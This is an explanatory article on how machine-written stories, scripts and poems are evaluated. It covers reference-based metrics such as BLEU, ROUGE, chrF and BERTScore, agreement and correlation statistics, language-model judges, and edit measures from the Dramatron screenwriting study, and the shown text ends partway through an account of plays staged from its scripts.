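# How machine-written creative text is assessed: similarity to a reference, word counts and expert judges

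## What is being assessed, and the main kinds of measure

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write short stories, film scripts and poems, either alone or with a person who prompts them and edits the results. Researchers assess this writing to rank the models, to compare them with human authors, or to learn whether a writing tool helps the people who use it. A story has no single correct version, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, and different kinds of evidence can support different conclusions.

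Suppose a model gets the prompt "a lighthouse keeper receives a letter" and writes a 600-word draft. We can compare the draft with a story that a person wrote from the same prompt, measure its length and the variety of its vocabulary, or ask a critic to judge it. The draft might share almost no phrases with the human story, match the requested length exactly, and bore the critic.

In *Parachute*, Shen and Wu (2023) sorted the measures that researchers use to evaluate co-writing systems, in which a person and a language model work on the same text. They drew on published evaluations, including that of the script-writing tool Dramatron. They list three ways to assess the finished text: comparing it with a ground truth, computing properties such as its word count, and having external experts assess it. They call the finished text the artifact, a useful term because it doesn't imply how much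 of the text the person or the model wrote.

"Reference text" is a better term than "ground truth", which suits tasks with a right answer. A human story about the lighthouse keeper is only one of many possible good stories. In *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?*, a survey of story evaluation, Yang and Jin (2024) point out that most story-generation tasks have no standard result to compare against.

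These kinds of measure also overlap more than the list suggests. Shen and Wu class an article's word count as a measure that needs no ground truth, and the difference in length between an earlier and a later version as one that does, though both are found by counting words. Outside judges may be people with professional experience in writing or criticism, general readers recruited online, or language models. The line between expert and general reader varies from study to study.

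### The writer's view and the tool's share

Parachute has a separate group of measures for what writers think of their own text, including whether it met their goal, whether they feel proud of it and whether they feel they own it. These answers describe the writer's relationship to the text, which can differ from the text's quality. A writer can be proud of a dull story, or disown a good one because the machine supplied most of the sentences. Yang and Jin likewise treat story quality and user experience as two separate things that a study of co-writing has to cover. The two are easy to confuse, and Parachute's own table lists the statement "The article I wrote with AI is creative" among the measures of the artifact, although it is the writer who answers it.

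Even a perfect measure of the artifact would not show how much the tool contributed. Shen and Wu illustrate this with a professor and a first-year student who each write a scientific paper with a language model. The professor's paper will probably be better, but the professor might have written nearly the same paper unaided, while the student may have gained a lot in structure and grammar. If the professor would score 9 out of 10 with or without the tool, and the student improves from 4 to 6 with it, the professor has the higher final score even though only the student benefited from the tool.

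Shen and Wu propose assessing change instead, such as the difference in quality between two successive drafts by the same writer. That helps, but writers also improve their drafts without a machine, so a cleaner comparison has the same person write with and without the tool being studied.

*COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) came close to that design. Fourteen graduate students each wrote two blog posts of 750 to 1,000 words. For one they used CoWriter, which leads the writer through steps such as brainstorming, outlining and review. For the other they used an ordinary chat window and a shared document, with the same underlying model. The researchers varied which system came first and which topic went with it. Since every student used both systems, a strong writer raised the average for both. The design isolates the effect of the guided workflow, but nobody wrote without a language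 model, so the study cannot show what the model itself added.

The evaluation used several kinds of evidence. Students rated 37 statements after each session and answered 13 comparative questions at the end. Activity logs recorded the minutes spent, messages sent and revisions made. Five people compared 30 pairs of posts on 19 questions, such as which post had more unique ideas and which had the clearer structure, and three language models answered the same questions about 48 pairs. The researchers also checked the posts' citations against the source papers and found almost no difference between the two systems. They didn't use a reference text, which makes sense because there was no correct blog post about smartphones and family life to compare against.

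Eleven of the fourteen students were more willing to publish the CoWriter post under their own name, and one favoured the ordinary setup. The human raters also leaned towards the CoWriter posts, most clearly on interestingness and linguistic fluency. Their ratings need some care because three of the five raters had taken part as writers and so had used both systems, although none rated a pair containing their own post. Each student also wrote on two different topics, and the raters compared posts on the same topic, so every pair set one student's post against another's. A preference within a single pair could therefore reflect a difference in the students' writing ability. Averaging over pairs reduces this problem, since each student contributed one post to each condition, but fourteen writers is a small sample. The posts were also factual, with citations, and Amar and colleagues suggest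 that creative writers may want less guidance.

### Creativity, quality and enjoyment

Psychologists commonly define creativity by two requirements, originality and effectiveness, and research on text often calls these novelty and appropriateness. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) divide appropriateness into whether a phrase makes sense on its own and whether it fits the passage around it.

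Novelty alone is not enough to make a phrase creative. "He tended at cloud finger" is new but means nothing. GPT-5 produced a line about someone saying the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is grammatical and quite possibly new, but does not fit its context. "Even when you're here, you're not here" uses ordinary words in an ordinary order, yet one of the expert writers in the study judged it creative for the way it conveyed the narrator's emotional absence. These writers seldom called a phrase novel unless it also worked, and only 5% of their "novel" marks went to phrases they had also marked as out of place. People rating novelty apparently take some account of appropriateness without being told to, while a program that counts rare word sequences does not.

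Novelty also depends on what a text is compared with. *Creative Priming* (2026) frames this as the question "novel to whom?" and defines a response's originality as its distance from a chosen set of other responses. The choice of set can change the result. For example, a story which reveals that a lighthouse keeper's letter came from her drowned husband may seem fresh to one reader even if the same model has already written 39 stories with that ending.

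One way to combine novelty and appropriateness is to count a model's novelty score only if its appropriateness reaches a minimum. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) does this when scoring the words that models produce in answer to a cue. Every model reached the minimum at every setting, so novelty alone determined the main ranking. Because such a low minimum has little effect, the researchers sensibly also plotted the two scores against each other.

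Quality differs from creativity, since a conventional detective story can be very well made. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), judges rate eleven dimensions instead of giving a single ambiguous score, with separate ratings for literary value, novelty and overall creativity. Enjoyment differs from both and is more personal. Yang and Jin count interestingness, empathy, surprise and character development among the aspects that depend most on the reader's taste.

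Studies sometimes combine these targets. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, pooled five collections of rated stories to model what individual readers prefer. In four of them, they added up each reader's marks on every dimension, and in the fifth they counted how many yes-or-no tests a story passed. This gave one preference score per story, which their purpose required, but the total does not show whether a story earned its marks for readability or originality.

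### Correlation, agreement and odds

Much of the evidence about these measures is reported using a few statistics. One is correlation, which describes how far two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). A common version, Kendall's, is the number of pairs of stories that both sets of scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four stories make six pairs, so if a computed measure and a critic's scores give the same order for five pairs and opposite orders for one, the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Another version, Pearson's, uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

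Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, had online workers rate 1,056 stories on relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. Coherence and engagement were the most closely correlated, at 0.62, while the correlation between relevance and surprise was only 0.16. A measure that tracks one criterion well may therefore be a poor guide to another.

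The same researchers distinguish two ways of testing an automatic measure against human ratings. For story-level correlation they take the stories that different systems wrote from one prompt, correlate the measure with the human ratings, and average the result over all prompts. For system-level correlation they first average each system's scores over all its stories, and only then correlate. The two can come out very differently from identical data, as in this invented case with three systems and two prompts:

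| | System A | System B | System C | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (same for both prompts) | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Measure, prompt 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Measure, prompt 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Measure, average of both prompts | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.00 |

The story-level correlation is 0.33 and the system-level correlation is perfect, because the measure's mistakes on single stories cancel out in the averages. Chhun and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Most of the 72 automatic measures they tested had weak or moderate correlations with human ratings at the story level (under 0.5) and higher ones at the system level (mostly between 0.4 and 0.7). The higher figures give some support for using these measures to choose between two models, but not for using them to judge whether this lighthouse story is any good. Even that support is limited, since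 the system-level figures are based on only ten systems.

All of this treats the human ratings as the standard, which raises the matter of whether the humans agree with one another. For judgments in categories, such as creative or not creative, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

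If two judges agree on 80 stories out of 100 and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of zero means the judges agree no more often than they would by chance.

Kappa can be low even when judges agree on most items, if one category is rare. Suppose two judges each call 7% of phrases novel. They would agree about 87% of the time by chance, mostly on phrases that neither finds novel, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of just 0.39. Saakyan and colleagues, with about 7% of their annotations marking a phrase as novel, used a variant that sets chance agreement by the number of categories. For a yes-or-no question it assumes 50%, so the same 92% gives 0.84. They reported 0.78 for novelty. The choice is defensible, but that figure is not directly comparable with an ordinary kappa from another study. Agreement figures can also differ in what was rated.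 The average kappa of 0.54 reported by Amar and colleagues concerns how people and a language model labelled chat messages, not how anyone judged the finished posts.

The usual statistic for ratings on a numerical scale is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the stories. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) compares a version that measures consistency with one that measures absolute agreement. If one judge gives three stories 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, their consistency is a perfect 1 but their absolute agreement is 0.33.

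In the study by Chhun and colleagues, the coefficients ranged from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity. These are for the average of three workers' ratings, which is steadier than one worker's ratings. For a single worker, the standard conversion gives coefficients between 0.11 and 0.30. No automatic measure can closely match ratings this noisy, so some of the weak correlations above probably reflect the raters as much as the measures.

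The last statistic, the odds ratio, compares how often something happens under two conditions. Odds are the chance that a thing happens divided by the chance that it does not. *Measuring dichotomous outcomes using risk ratios, odds ratios, and the risk difference*, a medical tutorial, gives the arithmetic, which also applies to stories. If judges approve 100 of 200 stories from one system and 150 of 200 from another, the odds are 1 and 3, and the odds ratio of the first to the second is 1/3, or 0.33. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing compared human excerpts with excerpts that models had produced from a prompt alone. The odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, close to an eightfold preference for the human text. The 95% confidence interval was 0.06 to 0.28,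 which corresponds to a preference of between about seventeen to one and under four to one.

When an outcome is rare, a large odds ratio can mean only a small absolute change. Saakyan and colleagues found that the odds of an expert calling a phrase creative rose by a factor of 1.96 with each standard deviation (a conventional unit of spread) of added rarity in its wording. If experts call 5 phrases in 100 creative to begin with, an increase of one standard deviation raises that to about 9 in 100.

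## Similarity to a reference text

The oldest automatic measures score how similar a machine-written text is to a reference text. Story researchers borrowed them from translation and summarisation, where developers wanted a cheap substitute for human judges. Chhun and colleagues noted in 2022 that most work on story generation still relied on two of them, BLEU and ROUGE.

Suppose a story has reached the sentence "She carried her husband's letter out to the garden." The human-written reference continues, "she buried the letter under the pear tree". One program writes "she buried the pear under the letter tree", which is nonsense. Another writes "nobody would ever read what he had written", which continues the story well.

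### Counting shared words and letters

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed scoring a machine translation by its closeness to one or more professional translations. The metric compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It calculates precision, the share of n-grams in the candidate text that also occur in a reference, and combines the precisions for runs of one to four words.

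Plain precision is easy to fool, so BLEU has two corrections. A translation that reads "the the the the the the the" would score 7 out of 7 against "the cat is on the mat", since every word occurs there. BLEU therefore credits a word only as often as it appears in a single reference, which here brings the score down to 2 out of 7. The other correction deals with very short texts. The fragment "of the" can have perfect precision, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty whenever the candidate is shorter than the reference:

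brevity penalty = e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the candidate

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

For "of the" against a reference of 16 words, the penalty is e^(−7), or about 0.001. The scrambled pear sentence gets no penalty because it is as long as its reference. It matches 8 of 8 single words, 5 of 7 pairs, 1 of 6 triples and none of the 5 four-word runs. BLEU multiplies these fractions, so the sentence scores zero. If we stopped at pairs, it would score 0.85. Papineni and colleagues expected such zeros to be extremely rare, because BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set before dividing. They are very common when BLEU scores a single sentence, and some versions smooth the counts to avoid them.

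ROUGE, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced for summaries in 2004, turns the division round. It takes the matching n-grams as a share of those in the reference. This is recall, and it measures how much of the reference the candidate recovers:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

The scrambled sentence contains all eight words, so its ROUGE-1 is 1.0, and its ROUGE-2 is 5/7, or 0.71. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that is "she buried the … under the … tree", which has six of the eight words, so ROUGE-L is 0.75. Lin gives an example of why order matters. Compared with "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2, since each shares only the pair "the gunman", but their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5.

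Both measures treat "kill" and "killed" as entirely different words. The measure chrF gets round this by counting runs of characters. It averages the precision P over runs of different lengths, usually one to six characters, does the same for the recall R, and combines the two:

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The number β sets how much more recall counts than precision, and is 2 in the common version. With spaces ignored, the scrambled sentence gets a chrF of 0.85 and the sensible one gets 0.16. Even the 0.16 comes from coincidental matches in spelling, such as the string "the", which appears in "what he" once the space is removed.

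| Next line | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she buried the pear under the letter tree | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| nobody would ever read what he had written | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

Four of the five scores favour the nonsense and BLEU can't separate the two lines.

### Matching meanings

A paraphrase can share few words with its original. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares the two-word run "people like" with the reference, while the second means the same thing but shares only "cars". The BERTScore measure compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meaning, instead of matching exact words.

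BERTScore first cuts both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a language model turns each token into an embedding. The embedding depends on the surrounding sentence, so "letter" gets different numbers in "she posted the letter" and "the letter Q". The program then computes the cosine similarity of every token in one text with every token in the other, which is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. For recall, it pairs each reference token with the most similar token in the candidate and averages those similarities. Precision starts from the candidate's tokens instead. The usual final score combines them:

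F = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Users can also give rare words more weight, on the view that "pear" is more informative than "the".

Unrelated sentences still get fairly high raw scores, because embeddings tend to occupy a narrow range of directions. Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged the scores of a million random sentence pairs and set that average as the new zero. If random pairs average 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 0.25. This rescaling makes scores easier to read without changing any ranking.

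BERTScore generally matched human judgments better than the older measures when tested on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. In both tasks, a paraphrase of the reference is a good answer. In the garden example, BERTScore would give credit for "she hid his note beneath the tree". It would probably also rate the scrambled sentence highly, since each word has a close counterpart in the reference. But "nobody would ever read what he had written" is a different continuation rather than a paraphrase, so an accurate measure of shared meaning ought to give it a low score.

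### A prompt with many good answers

All these measures assume that good answers resemble the reference more than bad ones do. This holds only roughly, even in translation. Papineni and colleagues observed that a sentence usually has many "perfect" translations, and that a fluent phrase such as "East Asian economy" scores lower if the references all have "economy of East Asia". The same set of about 500 sentences, translated by one person, scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four.

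They addressed this by averaging over many sentences and using references by several translators, so that chance differences in wording would affect all systems alike and cancel out. They found that one reference per sentence could be enough to preserve the ranking of systems, as long as the references came from more than one translator. This works because translators choose different words but have to convey the meaning of the same source text.

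A story prompt allows many good continuations. A third program might have the woman's spade strike something hard, and a fourth might have a neighbour call over the fence. Nobody can collect enough references to cover them all, so the score depends heavily on which ones the references include. If we added "nobody would ever read what he had written" to the references, that line's ROUGE-1 score would rise from 0 to 1, even though the line hadn't changed.

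The argument that the accidents cancel out is also weaker here. A system that always produces the most predictable next event may come close to the human version more often than a system that produces less predictable ones. That would consistently bias the scores against the second system, even with a larger test set. The size of the bias will depend on how predictable the human stories are.

High scores are also a problem. A BLEU of 1 would mean that the program had reproduced the human story word for word, which is excellent in translation but plagiarism in fiction. Novelty measures instead penalize overlap with existing text, sometimes a web-scale collection. Comparison makes more sense when the two texts are versions of the same piece. For example, edit distance and Jaccard similarity can show how much a writer has revised a machine's draft.

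The human story isn't always better. One prompt in the study by Chhun and colleagues has a dead exterminator fighting every creature he ever killed. Three workers rated the human story on six criteria, and their marks average 3.0 out of 5. A machine story containing the sentence "hell was a young man, and he was lying on his floor" averaged 3.2. The machine story's ROUGE-1 was 0.33 and its BERTScore 0.52, while the human story, compared with itself, scored 1 on both. Three ratings are too few to show that the machine story was better, but the example does show that people who score stories this way assume the reference is better.

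### Testing the measures on stories

That example comes from HANNA, a collection of 1,056 rated stories that Chhun and colleagues built to test whether this mattered in practice. For each of 96 prompts, it has one human story and one from each of ten systems. Three of the systems were designed specifically to generate stories, and the other seven were general language models that the researchers had trained further on stories.

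Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each story from 1 to 5 on each of the six criteria. Every level had a written description. For example, a 5 for surprise required an unexpected ending that the story had given enough clues to foresee. Workers earned 28 cents a story. The researchers rejected ratings made in under 30 seconds and asked workers to name the first character mentioned, to check that they had read the text.

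Workers saw the human story next to the one they were rating, so they could calibrate their judgments. This may have made the reference-based measures agree more closely with the ratings, because a worker who has just read one version may mark down a story for departing from it. No workers in the study rated stories without seeing the human one, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

Agreement was modest. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.56 for complexity to 0.28 for surprise, with relevance at 0.48, engagement at 0.46, empathy at 0.34 and coherence at 0.29. Perhaps surprisingly, people agreed less on whether a story made sense than on whether it was engaging. The coherence figure is very uncertain, though, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.48.

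The researchers left out the human stories when they correlated the 72 automatic measures with the ratings. This table lists the measure with the strongest Pearson correlation for each criterion, ignoring sign because a lower score is better on some measures. The gap between story-level and system-level correlations is widest among these measures.

| Criterion | Best measure for single stories | Correlation | Best measure for whole systems | Correlation |
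|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | BARTScore (story and prompt) | 0.43 | ROUGE-S | 0.80 |
| Coherence | Repeated three-word runs | 0.38 | BaryScore | 0.88 |
| Empathy | S3 | 0.33 | BaryScore | 0.90 |
| Surprise | Share of new words | 0.33 | BARTScore (story and human story) | 0.93 |
| Engagement | BERTScore recall | 0.43 | DepthScore | 0.93 |
| Complexity | chrF | 0.59 | DepthScore | 0.96 |

BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to one text given another. BaryScore and DepthScore compare sets of embeddings. S3 is a trained measure from summarisation. ROUGE-S counts pairs of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with any gap between them.

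In the single-story column, the best measure of relevance compares the story with its prompt and doesn't use the human story. The best measures of coherence and surprise are simple counts that need no reference. The strongest correlation in that column, 0.59, accounts for only about a third of the variation in ratings. The differences among the top three measures for each criterion were not statistically significant, so their order means little. The advantage of chrF and BERTScore over BLEU and ROUGE was significant for every criterion except relevance.

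Chhun and colleagues mainly advised researchers to rely on human annotation, because the automatic results were weak overall. For researchers who must use an automatic measure, they recommended chrF for single stories and BARTScore for comparing systems.

### Would the high figures survive today?

HANNA is now dated. Its best system was a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, whose stories had an average rating of 2.73, against 3.76 for the human stories. A program could assess such stories fairly well by detecting breakdowns, and a count of repeated phrases did track coherence better than 71 other measures. Present-day models seldom get stuck repeating themselves in a short story, so such a count would have little to detect in their work.

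The system-level correlations also rest on only ten systems, whose average ratings are unevenly spread. Eight systems averaged between 2.36 and 2.73, while the other two, Fusion and HINT, scored 2.14 and 1.86. Based on these published averages, HINT alone accounts for about half of the variance among the ten systems, and the two together for about 65%. A measure that gave those two low scores would get a high Pearson correlation even if it ordered the other eight poorly. Choosing the best of 72 measures on so few systems further inflates the winner's correlation.

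Two of the researchers' own checks support this. In the first, they removed the weakest systems step by step and recomputed the correlations. For coherence, empathy, surprise and engagement, the correlations dropped at first and recovered only when so few systems remained that the recovery meant little. For relevance, the correlations rose as systems were removed.

The other check compared the systems in pairs. The researchers repeatedly resampled the stories to see whether the human ratings separated the two systems with 95% confidence, and then whether each automatic measure gave the same result. DepthScore and BaryScore, which have most of the highest system-level correlations in the table, did very badly. Someone choosing between two good models has to make this same kind of comparison, so a system-level correlation of 0.9 on HANNA is little evidence that a measure will help them choose.

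Two years later, the same group found in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) that language models prompted to rate stories were better than the existing automatic measures at comparing systems, the task those measures did best.

### Do recall scores reward length?

Recall divides the number of matches by the length of the reference, which is fixed, so adding words to the artifact can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose the human story contains the word "the" 30 times, and one word in 20 of a machine's story is "the". At 300 words the machine's story matches 15 of them, and at 600 words it matches all 30. The longer story gets more credit even though it uses "the" at the same rate. BERTScore's recall has a similar weakness, since every added token is another chance to find a close match for something in the reference. Precision penalizes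 extra text that doesn't match the reference, but chrF with β set at 2 gives precision less weight than recall.

In the HANNA results, ROUGE-1 recall, which compares each story with a human one word by word, had a rank correlation of 0.51 with complexity on single stories. Text length had a correlation of 0.50, so the comparison was barely more informative than a word count. The leading measure, chrF, reached 0.54.

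Reference-based scores seem to partly reward length, judging from the formulas and these correlations, but Chhun and colleagues did not test this directly. Length may also be a legitimate clue to complexity. Workers gave high marks for complexity to stories with several developed elements, such as realistic characters, precise descriptions and an intricate plot, and a longer story has more room for them. For the other five criteria, length was not among the five best measures. To test the effect of length directly, researchers could compare only stories of similar length, or cut them all to the same length before scoring, and see how much of the correlation remained.

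### Literary translation

Literary translation is better suited to comparison with a reference. It is creative, but the original determines the characters, events and images, so two good translations should have much in common. *Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) tested how well automatic measures agree with professional translators on such texts.

The study used six texts of roughly 150 words each, three in English and three in Russian. Each set of three has a poem, a passage from a literary short story and a passage from a thriller. The results cover translations from English into Dutch and Catalan and from Russian into Dutch. Each text has three versions per target language, for a total of 27 translations: one by a professional literary translator, one by GPT-4o, and a machine translation that a professional corrected.

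The assessment began with the places in the original that nobody can translate by routine, such as metaphors, idioms and wordplay. Three doctoral students who were also translators marked how each version handled them. A "creative shift" departs from the original's form or meaning in order to solve the problem, while a "reproduction" keeps close to it. When a character named Sally "had emerged from her book", the Catalan translator wrote that she had lifted her head, which counts as a shift. The machine wrote that she had come out, a reproduction. Professional literary translators marked errors, weighted by severity, and awarded "kudos" for particularly good solutions. A single index combines these:

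creativity index = (creative shifts / difficult places − (error points − kudos) / words in the original) × 100

A professional corrected a machine translation of Amy Lowell's poem "A Bath" into Dutch. For this version, the published figures work out to 8 shifts in 24 difficult places, with 8 error points and 4 kudos over 172 words, which gives an index of 31. Across the collection, the professionals' own translations scored highest, followed by the corrected machine translations and then the raw ones.

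The researchers compared these annotations with nine automatic measures, including BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and several trained specifically to assess translations. Agreement was weak. The highest correlation with errors was 0.39, for BLEURT, a trained measure. The highest correlation with creative shifts was 0.2, for both BLEU and chrF, and four of the nine were negative. Overall, the trained measures did no better than simple n-gram counting, although other research on translation has found them considerably more reliable.

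This result is partly due to how the comparison works. If one translator has Sally lift her head and another has her look up from the page, both have made a creative shift, but their wording doesn't match. Several translators might write a reproduction in nearly the same words. Inventive solutions therefore tend to score low against a single reference, even in a task where the content is fixed.

The old measures did better on average scores. In all three language pairs, BLEU, chrF and a measure of editing effort called TER ranked the corrected versions above the raw machine ones, as the professionals did. BLEURT and another trained measure, COMET, got the order wrong in two of the three pairs. The margins were sometimes small. For English to Catalan, BLEU gave the corrected versions 16.0 and the raw ones 14.6, on a scale of 0 to 100, while the professionals' index was 15 for the corrected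 versions and −32 for the raw ones. As in HANNA, a measure that was a poor guide to any one text could still rank two sources of writing correctly when its scores were averaged over several texts.

Correlations with creative shifts were much higher for thrillers than for poems. Gerrits and colleagues suggest that the measures work better on less creative writing, which would fit the argument above, but the evidence is limited. The human translations served as the references, so the measures that need a reference could be tested on only 18 translations, six per genre. With 18 texts, a correlation of 0.39 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.7. The passages were also very short, and some of the measures may do better on longer ones. The study gives good reason to distrust these scores for literary work, but it can't show that they penalise creativity.

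### Using a reference to set a standard

Many researchers who assess stories have moved away from reference texts. Yang and Jin consider BERTScore and BARTScore better than BLEU and ROUGE at capturing meaning, but still not very effective for stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that open-ended narratives have no ground truth, and its test is built from 2,480 human-labelled comparisons between stories. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes language-model judges as attractive partly because they need no reference text.

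Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, argue for keeping the human reference story but using it as an example of good work. A language model judges whether the machine's story or the reference is better, instead of measuring how similar they are. Without a reference, different judges may apply different standards for, say, an original theme. A published story gives them a common standard. The machine's story can also differ from the reference in every sentence without losing marks for it.

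A language model extracts the plot of a story published in *The New Yorker*, and each system under assessment writes a story from that plot. The judge then compares each result with the original on 14 tests of creativity, using five levels from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". It makes each comparison twice, with the order of the stories reversed, because language models can favour whichever text comes first. A story passes a test if its average rating is "slightly worse" or better, and its score is the number of tests it passes. The threshold is lenient on the assumption that a *New Yorker* story is well above the minimum for creative writing.

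The researchers applied this to 12 published stories and 36 machine versions that experts had already rated. When Claude 3.5 judged the stories with the reference instead of without it, the share of pairs it ordered the same way as the experts rose from 0.64 to 0.75, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.49. GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen2 also improved, though Qwen2 only reached 0.61 on pairs. The gain came partly from asking the judge to analyse the stories before giving a verdict. Removing either that step or the reference made the results worse.

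The sample is small. Twelve plots with three machine stories each give 36 pairs, so the improvement for Claude 3.5 amounts to 27 pairs in the right order instead of 23. Li and colleagues also chose the passing threshold because it gave the closest match to human rankings, so the result might be weaker on new stories. The judges are now old models, and a current one might gain less from being given an example.

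The method has limits that more data would not remove. If every machine story is far below the reference, all of them get the lowest mark and the scores can't rank them. The choice of reference also favours one kind of writing. A judge who compares everything with *New Yorker* fiction may undervalue a fairy tale or an experimental piece that isn't meant to resemble it. Finally, every plot needs a suitable reference story. In a second test, on 50 texts from five storylines, the researchers had no stories by expert authors, so they used GPT-4's, which had the highest ratings. The scores still agreed well with human ones, but they now measured how close the other writers came to GPT-4's standard.

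## How much the writer changed the machine's draft

When a person edits a machine's story, researchers can compare the finished version with the machine's draft instead of with a reference text by someone else. The calculations are similar, but the results are harder to interpret. Closeness to a reference is supposed to be good, whereas a writer might leave a draft mostly unchanged because they were happy with it, ran out of time or didn't care.

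### Four measures of change

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Word edit distance counts these operations in words. Ten changed words matter more in a short poem than in a screenplay, so relative edit distance takes length into account:

relative edit distance = edit distance / length of the machine's draft

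Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that occur in both versions, divided by the number that occur in either. The lemma-based version first reduces each word to its dictionary form, so "stood" and "stands" both count as "stand". The signed length difference is the length of the final text minus the length of the draft, so it is negative if the writer cut more than they added.

Here are three edits of the sentence "The old house stood silently on the hill":

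| Edited sentence | Word edit distance | Relative distance | Jaccard similarity | Length change (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The house stood on the hill | 2 | 0.25 | 0.71 | −2 |
| The old house burned silently on the hill | 1 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0 |
| The hill stood silently on the old house | 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |

The draft has eight words but only seven different ones, because "the" occurs twice. The first edit keeps five of the seven, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 5/7, or 0.71. In the second, the two versions share six of eight different words, which gives 0.75. The second edit is smaller than the first by all four measures, even though it sets the house on fire and the first barely changes the scene. The third edit makes the sentence nonsense without changing its vocabulary or length, so it shows up only in the two distances.

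Relative distance also depends on the unit counted. In characters, the first edit has a relative distance of 13/40, or 0.325, while the second stays at 0.125. The score can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage. A writer who triples the length of a draft will get a score of at least 2.

### What the Dramatron writers changed

In *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022) used these measures to study Dramatron, a script-writing tool built at DeepMind. The writer supplies a log line, a very short summary of the central conflict. A language model then produces a title, characters, a plot outline, location descriptions and finally the dialogue, using the earlier parts as prompts for the later ones. At each step the writer can edit the text, ask for a continuation or generate another version. Fifteen theatre and film professionals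 co-wrote scripts this way in sessions of about two hours.

The researchers wanted to know whether the tool contributed new ideas or only expanded on the writer's own. They compared the machine's drafts with the edited versions and treated the distances as signs of engagement with the tool. Parachute lists the same measures under "ground truth", which is misleading here, since nobody regarded Dramatron's drafts as the right answer. (The main text of the Dramatron study also speaks of word edit distance, but its appendix gives a calculation in characters.)

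Four of the writers mostly added text and eight mostly cut it. Three of the four who added text were interested in staging their scripts, but the one writer who did stage some had mostly cut text. The writers tended to delete long location descriptions and repetitive dialogue, and to rewrite character descriptions.

The professionals who used Dramatron edited the plot outline least, but in interviews they complained of gaps in the logic, unfinished stories and characters without motives. The light editing is therefore not good evidence that plotting was Dramatron's strength. The professionals may have had little reason to polish the outline in a two-hour session, since an audience never hears it. A weak plot may also be too much work to repair by editing.

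These distances also don't measure the writer's choice between versions. A writer who generates five versions of a scene and keeps the best one unchanged has an edit distance of zero, even though choosing it was an artistic decision. Mirowski and colleagues therefore tested separately whether the scene summaries that writers chose shared more vocabulary with the log line than the ones they rejected, and found no evidence that they did (W = 28, p = 0.926). W comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between chosen and rejected versions by size and checks whether the larger ones tend to go in one direction.

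Because the test checked only for greater overlap, a p-value this close to 1 means that the differences tended toward less overlap. The researchers call this a strong trend, but a test for less overlap would have given a p-value a little above 0.07. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is suggestive at most. It does fit one participant's comment that they preferred the suggestion furthest from their own idea because they already knew what was in their head.

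The dialogue writers chose was not significantly less repetitive than the dialogue they rejected either (W = 57, p = 0.467). With only three cases to compare, the test had little chance of detecting a difference. Writers could also choose a repetitive scene and then delete the repetition, as several did.

### Reviews of the staged plays

In August 2022 the Edmonton company Rapid Fire Theatre staged five of the scripts at the city's Fringe festival, under the title *Plays By Bots*. The director, one of the fifteen participants, had co-written and edited them. At each performance the actors opened sealed envelopes containing the first half of a script, read it aloud for the first time in front of the audience, and improvised the rest.

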